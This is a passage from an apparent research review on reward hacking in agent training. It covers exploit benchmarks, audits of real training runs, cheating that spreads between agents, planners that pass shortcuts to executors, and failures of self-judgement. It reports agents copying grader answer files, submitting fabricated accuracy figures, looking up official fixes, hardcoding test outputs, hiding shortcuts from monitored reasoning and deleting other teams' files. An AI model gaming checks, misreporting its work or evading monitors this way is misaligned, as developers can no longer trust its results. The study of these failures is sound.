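In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often agents use such flaws when an honest solution is available. Each agent had a command line, a Python interpreter, a folder of files and 15 minutes per task. The four task families are building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through server logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. Each family has six steps, which agents attempt separately or as a chain in which later steps need the files from earlier ones.

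A program outside the agent's reach recomputes the correct answer. A separate set of rules searches the full log of the agent's actions for signs of an exploit, so a run can count as both correct and exploitative. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

An agent can pass a success check without doing the task if it can find the answers or if the check is incomplete. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. It found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them in two calls. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a prediction model. The submission checker confirmed only that certain files and numbers existed, so the agent submitted made-up accuracy figures and an empty model file.

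The benchmark covers 13 models, six of which appear below. The harder tasks have the same exploits as the standard tasks, but successful honest runs take a median of 23 tool calls rather than 12.

| Model | Task success | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
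| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and initial training data. V3 then had mainly supervised training, while R1-Zero had reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model. R1-Zero's standard exploit rate was higher in all four task families, and the 95% confidence intervals are far apart, at 0.1–2.6% for V3 and 10.0–18.5% for R1-Zero. Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association but not a clean test of reinforcement learning, because all of the later training differs. R1-Zero also had no supervised stage, which might itself discourage exploits. A model can do very well on these tasks without exploits, as Claude Opus 4.5 did.

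Newer models differ even more. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the safety firm Gray Swan found reward hacking in 0.8% of tests with GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's definition also covers overstepping boundaries, such as deleting another team's files to free up space, so its rates aren't comparable with Thaman's.

All 13 models in Thaman's study used at least as many exploits on the harder tasks as on the easier ones. This matters for a planner trained with GRPO, because training favours shortcuts most where honest plans fail. On a hard problem where every honest plan fails, a single plan that leads the executor to a successful shortcut gets the largest possible advantage, whereas it would get none on an easy problem where every plan passes.

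Thaman also tested four ways of hardening the environment: moving the grader out of reach and making it stricter, removing unnecessary files, verifying each step, and varying file names or codes from run to run. Each measure alone cut the exploit rate by 20% to 42%. Together they cut it from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The agents could evidently do most of the tasks without exploits. This is encouraging for training a planner, because it could still have a reward to learn from after shortcuts are removed.

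### An audit during training

A benchmark measures finished models, whereas training a planner is a continuing search for whatever scores well. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, describe what this search found in a real training run. Their company, General Reasoning, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a small organisation, with one copy acting as chief executive and hiring up to eight others as specialists. The copies share their weights and learn from one collective reward, so no executor stays frozen. Zarov and colleagues contrast this with Kimi K2.5, whose developers trained only the orchestrator and froze the agents under it.

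The run used 147 training environments, each with its own tasks and grader. Every one to three days, the team audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions for signs of trouble, such as attempts to read the grader's files or large clusters of identical scores. They also reconstructed the three best submissions in each environment to see what those submissions did. By the end, the team had made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories.

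The most common flaw was that agents could find the answers. In 60 environments, they received some form of the reference, such as the correct answer, the marking criteria or the names of hidden tests. They usually received it through feedback or error messages, not in a file they had to search for. Other environments left solutions where agents could recover them. Several software-repair environments included the project's full history, which contained the official repair.

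Removing that history did not stop sessions from looking up the answer. In a later audit of one of these environments, OpenSWE, 24 of 66 sessions fetched the project's code or the official repair from the internet. They averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the other 42. Those 24 sessions earned about 87% of the total score, so training on it would mostly reinforce looking up the answer. The sessions weren't assigned at random, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the lookup added, but honest success was probably rare, since the other sessions averaged only 0.05. Zarov and colleagues responded by restricting which addresses a session could reach.

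A model may pass the success check by remembering the answers. In a cricket-betting environment based on past matches, agents won 61.8% of their bets, while the market's odds implied a win rate of 57.5%. Zarov and colleagues consider this consistent with the model having learned the results in its original training.

Incomplete checks often gave too much credit for a constant answer. One environment asked for a graphics driver, and 93% of the visible test cases for one of its functions expected the function to report failure. The three best submissions scored between 0.71 and 0.76, and about 80% of each score came from reporting failure every time. The best honest driver scored 0.37. One correction is to score such tests with Youden's J:

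J = share of valid cases accepted + share of invalid cases rejected − 1

A driver that rejects everything is right in 93% of cases but has J = 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. A perfect driver has J = 1.

The audit also found a failed fix in an environment where agents had to write a C compiler. One submission instead contained a table of the correct outputs for the public test programs. The environment tested submissions on altered copies of those programs to defeat such tables, but the alterations were superficial, and the table still matched all 518 copies. It scored 1,247, while the best genuine compiler scored 289. Deeper alterations made the table fail 98.6% of the time. Zarov and colleagues regard new test programs for each submission as the complete fix, and advise securing the property that matters instead of blocking each exploit as it appears.

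This advice depends on someone noticing the problem, which they can't do from rewards alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. It considers a monitor that has every problem, response, pass mark, probability and gradient from training, but no other information about which responses are correct. The monitor cannot identify the false passes, because different assumptions about which passes are genuine fit the same record. Zarov and colleagues could find false passes because they used outside knowledge of what an honest solution looks like. To audit a planner in the same way, a developer would have to keep the executor's full logs, which aren't needed to calculate the reward.

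### Cheating that spreads between agents

In the audited run, agents found the shortcuts themselves. An executor might also take a shortcut because another agent's work or words suggest it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, with 20,111 agents. Each programming problem had one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade agents to tailor code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish.

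When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they read a shared record that labelled a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. All the agents had the same weights, so the difference came from what they had read.

Rejecting the cheat only partly deterred other agents. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the code of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, and 82% if it was labelled "accepted".

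In the experiment most relevant to planners, Vaid told agents working alone that the system labels a submission as accepted when it passes the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated. Without that statement, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. The statement was true and recommended nothing improper. A planner could easily write something similar, and training would reinforce it if it raised the pass rate.

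Other results suggest limits to the spread. Agents that saw an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. Fresh agents that received only the first agent's written notes cheated 39% of the time. A plan resembles these notes more than a shared conversation, although it normally concerns the current problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

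Vaid's agents were teammates rather than a planner and an executor, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted. About four-fifths of the agents were a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The rates would probably differ in other settings, but the experiments show that a change in text alone can turn an executor that seldom cheats into one that usually does.

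### When the shortcut is in the plan

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested planner–executor teams. They taught two open models facts about a flawed testing system, then trained them with GRPO to write programs that passed it. Both models learned to cheat. Hu and colleagues then used them as planners for 13 other models without this training, and compared them with a planner that had not learned to cheat.

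They counted a cheat as confirmed only if the program used a known exploit, passed the flawed check and failed a stricter one. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the executor submitted at least one confirmed cheat. The first three columns of results are for the more influential of the two planners, which is based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

| Executor | One attempt | Several attempts, fixed plan | Several attempts, revised plan | Honest planner, revised plan |
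|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.0 | 22.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.0 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2 | 12.9 | 13.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

All 13 executors, including models far more capable than the planner, carried out some of this planner's cheats. Cheating rates rise with several attempts, partly because each attempt is another chance to cheat. The other planner, based on Gemma-3-12B, had much less influence, and no executor's rate exceeded 1.2% in one attempt or 6.1% when the planner could revise.

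How often an executor copied cheats from a teammate's code didn't predict how often it carried out cheats in a plan, so a developer can't use a test of one to estimate the risk of the other. In a single attempt, Llama-3.3-70B copied no cheats from code written by the Qwen-based model, but it carried out that model's planned cheats on 16% of problems. Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from the code between 52% and 85% of the time, depending on the number of examples, but followed planned cheats on only 6% of problems.

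How the executor declines a shortcut also affects what the planner learns. Suppose an honest plan passes 40% of the time, and another plan contains a shortcut that passes 95% of the time when the executor takes it. Let c be the share of runs in which it does. If the executor otherwise ignores the shortcut and works honestly, the second plan's pass rate is

0.95c + 0.40(1 − c) = 0.40 + 0.55c

This pass rate is above 40% for any c greater than zero, so a planner gains by suggesting shortcuts even if the executor rarely takes them. If the executor instead stops and reports the problem, and the report counts as a failure, the pass rate is 0.95c. Suggesting the shortcut then helps the planner only if c is above about 0.42. It is therefore better to train a planner with an executor that stops and reports, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments, than with one that quietly corrects the plan.

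In Hu and colleagues' tests, asking executors to review and revise their own programs reduced cheating for every model tested, though most still cheated sometimes. Separate reviewers blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers let through more cheats when they could see that a program had passed the flawed check, so a developer should hide that result from them.

These experiments show that plans containing shortcuts can score well with ordinary executors, but not that training on an executor's success produces such plans. The planners had already learned to cheat on programming tasks before they wrote any plans. In the tests with shared code, a model given only the reinforcement learning or only the facts about the testing system spread almost no cheating, so a planner that knows little about the success check may be slow to find a shortcut. No published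 experiment appears to have tested the effect of training directly, by starting with an honest planner, training it on a frozen executor's success under a flawed check, and counting how often shortcuts appear in its plans.

### Grading the plan as well

A developer could have a judge model grade the text of each plan, so that a plan telling the executor to look up the answers would lose marks even if the executor passed the success check. TraceLift similarly multiplies uplift by a score for sound reasoning. Whether this helps depends on what the judge can tell from the text.

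General ratings of plan quality predict success poorly. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had a judge model rate plans from 0 to 3 on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. For individual tasks, the correlation between rating and success was never stronger than 0.181, so ratings explained at most about 3% of the variation in success. With DeepSeek-V4, step-by-step plans averaged a rating of 2.84 and succeeded 64% of the time. Plans from a search procedure averaged 2.53 but succeeded 91% of the time.

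The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judge. The search procedure carried out several plans and chose the best outcome, an advantage that a rating of a single plan can't reflect. Most ratings were also close to the maximum, so there was little variation to correlate with anything. A judge that can't predict success might still recognise an instruction to copy the answers, but Oota and colleagues did not test this.

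A more basic problem is that executors often depart from the plan. When Oota and colleagues gave plans to a general-purpose executor, it followed the steps in the declared order in only 12% to 45% of runs on three sets of tasks, depending on the model, and in 42% to 68% on a fourth. The automatic test used to measure this agreed only modestly with human readers, though about as well as two human readers agreed with each other. A plan's good grade is therefore limited evidence of what the executor will do.

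Once the grade becomes part of the reward, the planner also optimises against the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this with medical and science questions, where a judge model checks each answer against a list of criteria. Before training, the stronger of two judges agreed with a reference panel 92% of the time. During training, the panel still rejected 15–21% of the criteria that this judge newly credited in medicine, and 19–28% in science. These shares didn't grow as training went on, so the stronger judge limited the problem but didn't remove it.

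Penalising the text can also teach a model to leave things out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts affected the model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant.

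A shortcut is harder to leave out of a plan than out of private reasoning, because the executor has to read the plan. If the executor would not find the shortcut by itself, the planner has to communicate it in the plan, where a judge can look for it. But Hu and colleagues found that their Gemma-based planner sometimes presented exploits as legitimate parts of the program. An executor can also take a shortcut without discussing it. In Thaman's benchmark, models with visible reasoning gave no explicit justification for 28% of their exploits.

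The hardest plans for a judge to assess are those that contain no shortcut. Vaid's sentence about how the system accepts work would look harmless in a plan, so a judge would have no reason to mark it down. To discover its effect, a developer would have to examine what the executor did after reading it, or run the finished work through tests that neither the planner nor the executor had seen.

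## When the agent judges its own success

When a task has no hidden tests or answer key, developers can let the agent judge its own success, as Qiao and colleagues do with the reviewing panel in *Memory Intelligence Agent*.

A model can judge its own success in several ways, all of which measure how well it agrees with itself. It can grade its work against written criteria, or answer a question many times and count the most common answer as correct. A coding agent can write its own tests. Some training methods reward confidence, meaning the probability the model assigns to its own words.

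### Shared mistakes

Suppose a model misreads the meeting-room problem 30% of the time, treating a room as still occupied at the minute a meeting ends. It writes a program, then writes tests based on its reading of the problem. If the two readings were independent, the program would pass when both were right (49% of the time) or both were wrong (9%). About 84% of the passing programs would then be correct, up from 70% before testing. But if the same weights produce the same reading both times, every program passes and only 70% of them are correct, the same as before testing.

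Real models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models' errors coincide more often if they share a developer or a base architecture, which suggests choosing a judge that shares neither with the agent. But it also reports that errors coincide more often when both models are accurate, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found judges from different providers about as correlated as judges from the same one, so a separate judge may not be independent of the agent.

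Self-judgement can still work where checking is much easier than solving. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They used the model's own verdict on each solution as the reward. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checking, but their accuracy then recovered to above 50%. True success kept rising, from just over 60% to over 80% for an instruction-tuned model. A base model of the same size was less reliable, and learned with only one of two wordings of the checking instruction.

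### How a majority vote locks in an error

In majority-vote training, the model answers a question many times, and its most common answer becomes the label. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. After the update, the model answers again and the process repeats.

Suppose the correct answer appears in 40% of samples, one wrong answer appears in 45%, and the rest are scattered. He and colleagues apply the earlier formula for training under a KL penalty of strength β to one round of this reward. If the winning answer has probability p, its new probability is

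p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the winner's odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β) in every round. The other answers shrink in proportion. If the factor is 2, the probabilities change as follows:

| Round | Popular wrong answer | Correct answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| 1 | 62% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | 77% | 17% | 6% |
| 4 | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| 8 | 99.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

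Measured success is the share of answers that match the label, so it rises from 45% towards 100% while accuracy falls from 40% towards 0%. Real training takes a single gradient step per round, which slows the process but doesn't change its direction.

The proof assumes that the same answer wins every vote. With 64 samples, the correct answer would win the first vote about 31% of the time, and chance wins early on could shift training towards it. Larger votes make this less likely, since with 1,000 samples the wrong answer would win about 96% of the time.

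*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates sampling error from cases where the model's most likely answer is wrong. With two possible answers and 65 samples, the vote picks the wrong answer about 5% of the time if each sample has a 60% chance of being right, and about 95% of the time if that chance is 40%. Extra samples reduce sampling error but cannot help when the most likely answer is wrong. Developers generally can't detect this problem from the votes either, because a wrong answer can win as decisively as a right one.

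The same rule helps whenever the correct answer is the most common one, even if it appears in well under half of the samples. If training affected each problem separately, final accuracy would equal the share of problems on which the correct answer leads. Suppose the correct answer leads with 60% of the samples on 70 out of 100 problems, while on the other 30 it has 30% and a wrong answer leads. Training raises average accuracy from 51% to 70%. If the correct answer instead has 80% of the samples on 40 problems and the other 60 resemble the example in the table, accuracy falls from 56% to 40%, even though measured success approaches 100% in both cases.

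### Gains and collapses in training

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied majority-vote training to benchmark questions without using the answers. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. On another set of competition problems, a smaller model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy of its original majority vote. Teaching the model to always give its original majority answers could not have produced this result, so training on some questions must have helped with others.

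Part of the gain may have come from learning to finish an answer in the right form. Before training, the smaller model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest. That difference is surprisingly small if difficulty caused most of its failures. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest and 39.2% of the hardest, and its average response to the easiest problems shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624.

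Zuo and colleagues offer another explanation for the gains. On the AIME, the initial votes gave the correct label for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were right. Wrong answers were so scattered that most of them didn't match even a wrong label, so they correctly earned 0. The remaining errors still matter, because when the label is wrong, correct answers earn 0 and the only answers rewarded are wrong ones, which the update makes more common.

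Longer training on larger sets revealed a worse failure. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 maths problems. Accuracy on other tests initially rose as fast as it did with true labels, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed just as the reward jumped. The model had learned to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earns the maximum reward because the repeated answer wins every vote. The outcome is more extreme than in the earlier derivation, where each question keeps its own most common answer.

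He and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by varying the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples. Even with the most stable choices combined, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The size of the training set mattered more. Over 600 steps, training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally, and they found that the model moved less from its starting point with 32 problems than with 512. This would explain why Zuo and colleagues, whose AIME set has only 30 questions, saw mostly gains.

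In another test, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became more consistent in giving those wrong answers, but its accuracy rose on two separate maths tests. Training on a wrong label can therefore reinforce useful habits, such as a clear method of working.

Rewards for confidence fail in other ways. Rewarding the product of all the token probabilities in an answer favours short answers, because each extra token lowers the product. Models trained this way became too brief. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token led models to repeat themselves, since repeated text is easy to predict.

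In these experiments, the model being trained wrote the answers itself. A planner with a frozen executor could win the vote more directly, by leaking the same answer, right or wrong, in every plan. The experiments don't show how easily a planner would learn to do this.

### Tests that the agent writes for itself

A coding agent's own tests run the program, so they can catch a crash or an obvious error, but they are a weak guide to whether the program meets the specification. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents extend software features in stages and scored each stage with hidden tests. Agents ended 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 45.2% of stages where the agents' last tests failed. Within the same stage of the same task, the gap was only 5 percentage points.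 This comparison is closer to GRPO, which ranks plans for the same problem, so a planner rewarded for passing such tests would receive a very weak signal about correctness.

The agents' tests were least reliable after an earlier mistake. Among stages that followed a failed stage and ended with passing self-tests, only 24.5% also passed the hidden tests. In 94.9% of stages after a failure, the agents never noticed the earlier error. When their own tests failed, they usually said the failure was unrelated to their changes or existed before them, and they rarely checked.

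Agents also tend to test what they already expect to work. *VerifierBench* (2026) calls this "confirmatory self-testing". In one of its cases, an agent wrote a check that wrongly rejected repairs to certain files, then tested it only on repairs to other files. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed the mistake. This is consistent with an experiment in *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), where asking agents to write more or fewer tests made no significant difference to the final results.

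*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) gives a more favourable example. A strong coding agent, working from precise specifications, wrote programs that passed the hidden tests in every case, so its code and its own tests did not share a misreading of the specifications. The agent's tests did have gaps, though. When the researchers planted a fault in how one service linked certain keys to users, those tests all still passed, but an independent verifier found the fault.

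During training, a model can learn to exploit gaps like this for reward. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe how a model that writes both code and tests can earn easy rewards by writing trivial tests for its own programs. They instead trained two models, one to pass tests and the other to write tests that the first would fail. The resulting coding models did at least as well as models trained on tests written by people. However, the method runs every generated test against a known correct solution, so the models don't judge success entirely for themselves.

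### Scores that rise with each revision

Self-judgement can inflate scores without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), one language model acted as both author and judge of college application essays. The process began with 23 essays written by people. In each of five cycles, the judge gave feedback and a score, and the author then revised the essay. Human readers separately scored the essays using the same criteria.

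With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only area in which both sets of scores kept improving. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also inflated, but the human scores recovered in later rounds.

Shared weights were not enough to cause the inflation. A second GPT-3.5 judge, which saw each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the original judge's scores and the human readers' scores also became statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different numbers of previous rounds. Pan and colleagues did not test an author and judge based on different models, so they couldn't measure how much the shared weights contributed.

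Later studies of revision report mixed results. *FinLFQA* (2025) found that revising answers to financial questions with a model's own feedback made them worse for every model tested. Feedback from a 70-billion-parameter model helped a 3-billion-parameter model but not a 1-billion-parameter one. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a model kept revising its answers without a step to reject bad revisions, and the ninth answer beat the sixth only 40% of the time. Adding a judge that compared versions and could stop the process gave better results.

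Some gains from revision remain when the judge changes. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) had outside models score research ideas on a scale from 1 to 9, without telling them which ideas had been revised. Revised ideas averaged 6.87 and the others 5.31. But the choice of judge can determine whether revision appears to help. For one pair of methods in *STRIVE* (2026), a GPT judge gave its top rating to 28.3% of single-pass outputs and 74.8% of revised ones, while a Qwen judge gave it to 51.7% and 48.7%, respectively.

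### What the remedies leave open

Freezing the judge prevents the worst collapse. Shafayat and colleagues had the untrained model vote once on every problem, then used those fixed labels throughout training. Performance roughly matched the peak reached with changing labels and stayed stable. The model can no longer get a high reward by giving the same answer to every question, because the labels differ between questions. But in the 40% and 45% example, the frozen label is still usually wrong. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also separates the reward from the model being trained, and adds votes on reworded questions. These votes can expose an answer that depends on the wording, but not a misconception that survives rewording.

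A panel of different judges has the same weakness as the robot planner's ensembles of scorers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* points out that a panel can't rank outputs correctly if all its judges accept the same mistake.

Another remedy is to train only on problems where the majority vote is likely to be right. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of the DAPO problems with the strongest majorities, a selection that requires no true labels. Training did not collapse over three passes through these problems, and accuracy was comparable to that from training on the full set with true labels. But this selection leaves out the problems on which the model most needs help, and it still includes problems where a strong majority is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues' method, which makes more cautious updates after close votes, doesn't guard against these confident mistakes either.

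Developers can also reward rare answers to keep the model from settling on one. Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculate how large this bonus must be in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* In their model of a group of G samples with one leading answer, the bonus's coefficient must exceed 1/log(G − 1), or about 0.24 for 64 samples. It must be two to three times as large if the developer adds the bonus after GRPO has divided the rewards by their standard deviation. On MATH-500, a bonus added before the division prevented collapse and raised the chance that at least one of 32 answers was correct, but lowered the accuracy of a single answer. Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike preserves their order. Such exploration can keep a correct answer available for another method to find, but if the model gives that answer 40% of the time, it can't make it overtake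 a wrong one given 45% of the time.

Early stopping needs a few true labels. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other tests was close to its best at the same step. Stopping there preserves the gains up to the peak, but the model learns nothing further, whereas training with true labels kept improving accuracy. A set that small can reveal a collapse but may miss a slow decline, or a decline on a kind of problem it doesn't contain.

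Outside checks during training can correct a wrong majority as well as detect one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check answers before the vote, so that a popular wrong answer can lose the vote. This requires a tool that can check the answer, and a planner may learn to exploit the tool, as agents did with faulty graders. If checking every result is impractical, a developer might check only close votes. That would miss wrong answers that won by a wide margin, so some of the checks have to go to results chosen at random.

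## Does a planner trained on success come to aim at the score?

A planner can exploit a flawed success check without representing the check. Training makes high-scoring plans more probable, so a planner could come to use a phrase such as "room sweep, style 4" out of habit, because plans containing it had scored well. It would be aiming at the score if it predicted what the executor and the success check would accept and chose its plans based on that prediction.

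A planner with a habit and a planner that aims at the score can earn identical rewards in training, but they behave differently when something changes. Suppose a developer replaces the ten tests for the meeting-room problem, and the planner learns which cases the new tests leave out. A planner that aims at the score can write a plan suited to the new gaps at its first attempt, while one with a habit keeps using its phrase until further training removes it.

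That ability weakens the objection to the four-premise argument for concern that reinforcement learning can strengthen only plans the planner happens to write. A planner that works out where the tests are weak is likely to write an exploit that it would almost never find by chance.

### The case against aiming at evaluations

Turner (2022), in *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans*, argues that developers should not try to build agents that aim at high ratings for their plans. In the essay's main example, developers want a plan that produces an enormous number of diamonds. They build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan would yield, and train an actor to propose the plans that the grader rates highest. The argument has four steps:

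1. If training works as intended, the actor aims only at a high rating. Diamonds matter to it only as a way of getting one.
2. The grader overrates some plans. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter.
3. The actor can consider a vast number of plans, including some that yield few diamonds but mislead the grader into rating them above every honest plan.
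4. In searching for the highest rating, the actor is therefore searching for the grader's mistakes.

This can happen without any malfunction. The actor works to fool the grader while the developers work to stop it, a conflict Turner illustrates with a borrowed comparison to a toaster that has a small refrigerator inside. Turner also thinks "an inaccurate proxy" is too mild a description, because someone who loves pink diamonds and someone who loves white ones would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but an AI that aimed at evaluations of diamonds would not.

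The argument applies when the AI has to find a plan that its developers could not have specified. It doesn't apply when the grader approves only a few plans that the developers wrote out in advance, because such a grader leaves nothing to exploit. Turner expects little trouble of this kind when an agent chooses among very few actions, but serious trouble once the options include three-paragraph descriptions in English, which are about as long as the text a language-model planner writes.

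Turner's argument is about agents that aim at their grades, not every agent that is graded in training. If a developer rewards an agent with +1 for touching a diamond, the reward changes the agent's weights, and the resulting agent may pursue diamonds rather than rewards. So the argument explains what would be wrong with a planner that aims at S(p), but it doesn't show that training on S(p) produces one.

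As an alternative, Turner proposes an agent that pursues the goal itself. A mother could make her son care about doing what she would judge to be hard work, or she could make him care about working hard. If he cares about her judgement, he gains by misleading her. In Turner's story, the boy who cares about working hard walks away from his friends before class because he predicts that their talk about a video game will distract him during maths. He still makes and compares plans, but he isn't trying to get a high rating.

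The boy can also make mistakes. One reader suggested that he might read popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner agreed this could happen but said the boy would have made the error by accident rather than seeking it out. In a follow-up, *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022), Turner adds that such a goal needn't be exact. A pupil who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will probably both do well at school. An agent that can reason about its own thinking also has a reason to avoid plans that would mislead it, since they lead to fewer diamonds.

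### Replies to Turner

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied in the comments that giving the agent a direct goal only moves the problem. Any capable agent's plans have been strongly selected for something, and that something may be slightly wrong. The mother's son might come to value difficult challenges, and so enrol in ever harder courses and get ever worse grades. A developer might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones, reward the plan that produced them, and so train an agent to pursue pictures. Shah concluded that the human and the AI, taken as one system, have a Goodhart problem under both designs.

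He also argues that both designs depend on developers grading plans accurately. Developers must do this during training to give an agent the right goal, and if they can, they already have the accurate grader that Turner's actor would need. Shah calls this reasoning loose. Grading that is 80% of the way to perfect might be enough to instil a goal, while an agent that aims at the grade might require more than 99%.

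Another of Shah's replies concerns agents that reason about their own evaluators. Turner's essay describes Bill, who wants only to believe that he owns diamonds and studies neuroscience to delude himself better. Shah points out that even Bill might do more research before putting electrodes in his brain, to make sure he would still be the one enjoying the belief. Similarly, a good grader could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself, and reject any plan that involved looking for errors in the grader.

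Another commenter, defending Turner, answered that the grader has to rate at least one plan that makes it more reliable above every plan that tricks it. If it approves of the first kind of plan but rates a trick higher, the actor will choose the trick. On this view, developers who want an actor that aims at ratings must give it that aim and also build a grader that withstands everything the actor can devise, even after the actor becomes more capable. Developers who want an agent with a direct goal only have to give it that goal.

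The exchange ended close to agreement. The commenter still found direct goals more promising but accepted that this was not obvious. Shah said people often don't know what goal to give an AI, and that for such tasks he would choose an agent that aims at ratings over one with a direct goal, if those were the only two options. Both thought that understanding a model's internal reasons for its choices would help under either design.

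Turner's follow-up describes an agent with many values, each of which influences decisions in particular situations. A different objection was that a more mature agent might work out what those values are for, combine them into one explicit goal and maximise it, so that Goodhart's law would apply again. Another reader doubted that this is common, since few children who care about kindness and friendship give up those values when they adopt a broader moral theory as adults.

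Shah's point about training applies to a planner. If the tests contain no meeting that starts at the minute another ends, they reward the same plans whether the planner comes to aim at passing the tests or at a slightly wrong idea of a correct program. Turner's distinction matters once the planner faces a different check. A planner with a slightly wrong idea of correctness will tend to repeat its old mistake, whereas one that aims at passing will look for gaps in the new check.

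### Planning at run time

The ability to plan can make errors in a learned score more dangerous, even when developers have a perfect source of reward. Suppose the reward comes from people's judgements, which are accurate but take up their time. Developers then train a reward model to imitate the judgements, and train the agent against that model. Suppose too that the agent's only goal is exactly what the reward model measures. Whenever the agent does something new that the reward model overrates, people judge it and developers correct the reward model.

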